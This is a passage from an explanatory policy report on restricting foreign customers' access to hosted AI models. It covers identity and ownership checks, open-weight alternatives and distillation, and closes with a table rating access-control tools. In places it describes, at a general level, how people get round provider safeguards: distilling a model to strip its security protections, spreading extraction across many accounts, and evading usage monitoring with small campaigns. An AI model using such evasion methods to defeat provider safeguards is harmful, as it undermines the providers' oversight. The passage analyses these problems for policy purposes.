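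Some of the burden falls on users in allied countries. OpenAI accepts identity documents only from supported countries and requires the original document, so a refugee or a researcher with an expired passport may fail the check. The ownership bar can exclude a Singaporean programmer because of who invested in their employer. These burdens are much smaller than those of the June order.

Customers who dislike the checks or fear another shutdown can move to an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published and cannot take back. This option clearly appeals to a business like Legion LegalTech, which lost the model behind its product overnight. There is little public evidence on how many customers have switched because of access rules.

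Many of the published weights come from the companies in the table. Alibaba and DeepSeek have released models that anyone can download, and if Anthropic is right, some of Alibaba's recent Qwen models were trained partly on Claude's outputs. A customer whom Anthropic turns away might therefore get some of Claude's abilities from Alibaba for free. Anthropic's safeguards do not carry over to such a model. ASIS International reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, also warned in a memo that distillation lets foreign developers deliberately remove an American model's security protections.

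The case for strict customer checks is weaker for models whose abilities are already available in open weights. A provider that demands a passport for ordinary programming help may lose honest customers while doing little to stop hostile ones. Checks are easier to justify for the few models that can do something open models cannot, and companies have also used staged release for these models.

### The tools compared

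In the table, a tool works if it can stop foreign customers whether they hide their identities or give their real names. It works in part if it stops only some of these customers, or only makes misuse slower and easier to detect.

| Tool | Result for a hosted model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical threshold | Works in part | It can select the models that need care, but not the customers to refuse |
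| Licence by country and end use | Does not work | BIS probably cannot require one for a prompt, and the provider rarely knows what happens to the answer |
| List of barred parties | Works in part | A sanctions listing covers services, but a barred company can hide behind another name |
| Location check | Works in part | It stops people who connect openly from a barred country |
| Nationality check | Does not work | Providers cannot establish the citizenship and residence status of every user |
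| Ownership check | Works in part | It excludes subsidiaries that disclose their parents |
| Records and audits | Work in part | Logs have identified the companies behind large campaigns, usually after they had collected many answers |
| Penalties | Work in part | They make American providers careful but have little direct effect on developers in China |
| Usage monitoring | Works in part | It finds large, repetitive campaigns and can miss small ones |
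| Volume limits | Work in part | They force a distiller to use more accounts, and also obstruct heavy honest users |
| Account closure | Works in part | It ends one account's access at once, but the customer may have others |
| Less useful answers | Work in part | Zhipu gave up on Fable's hacking abilities and turned to less protected models |
| Staged access | Works, on limited evidence | The provider can investigate a few hundred customers properly |
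| Withdrawal | Works | Nobody can use the model, including the customers it was meant for |
| Incident reporting by the developer | Works in part | It informs officials however the model is delivered, but does not block any customer |
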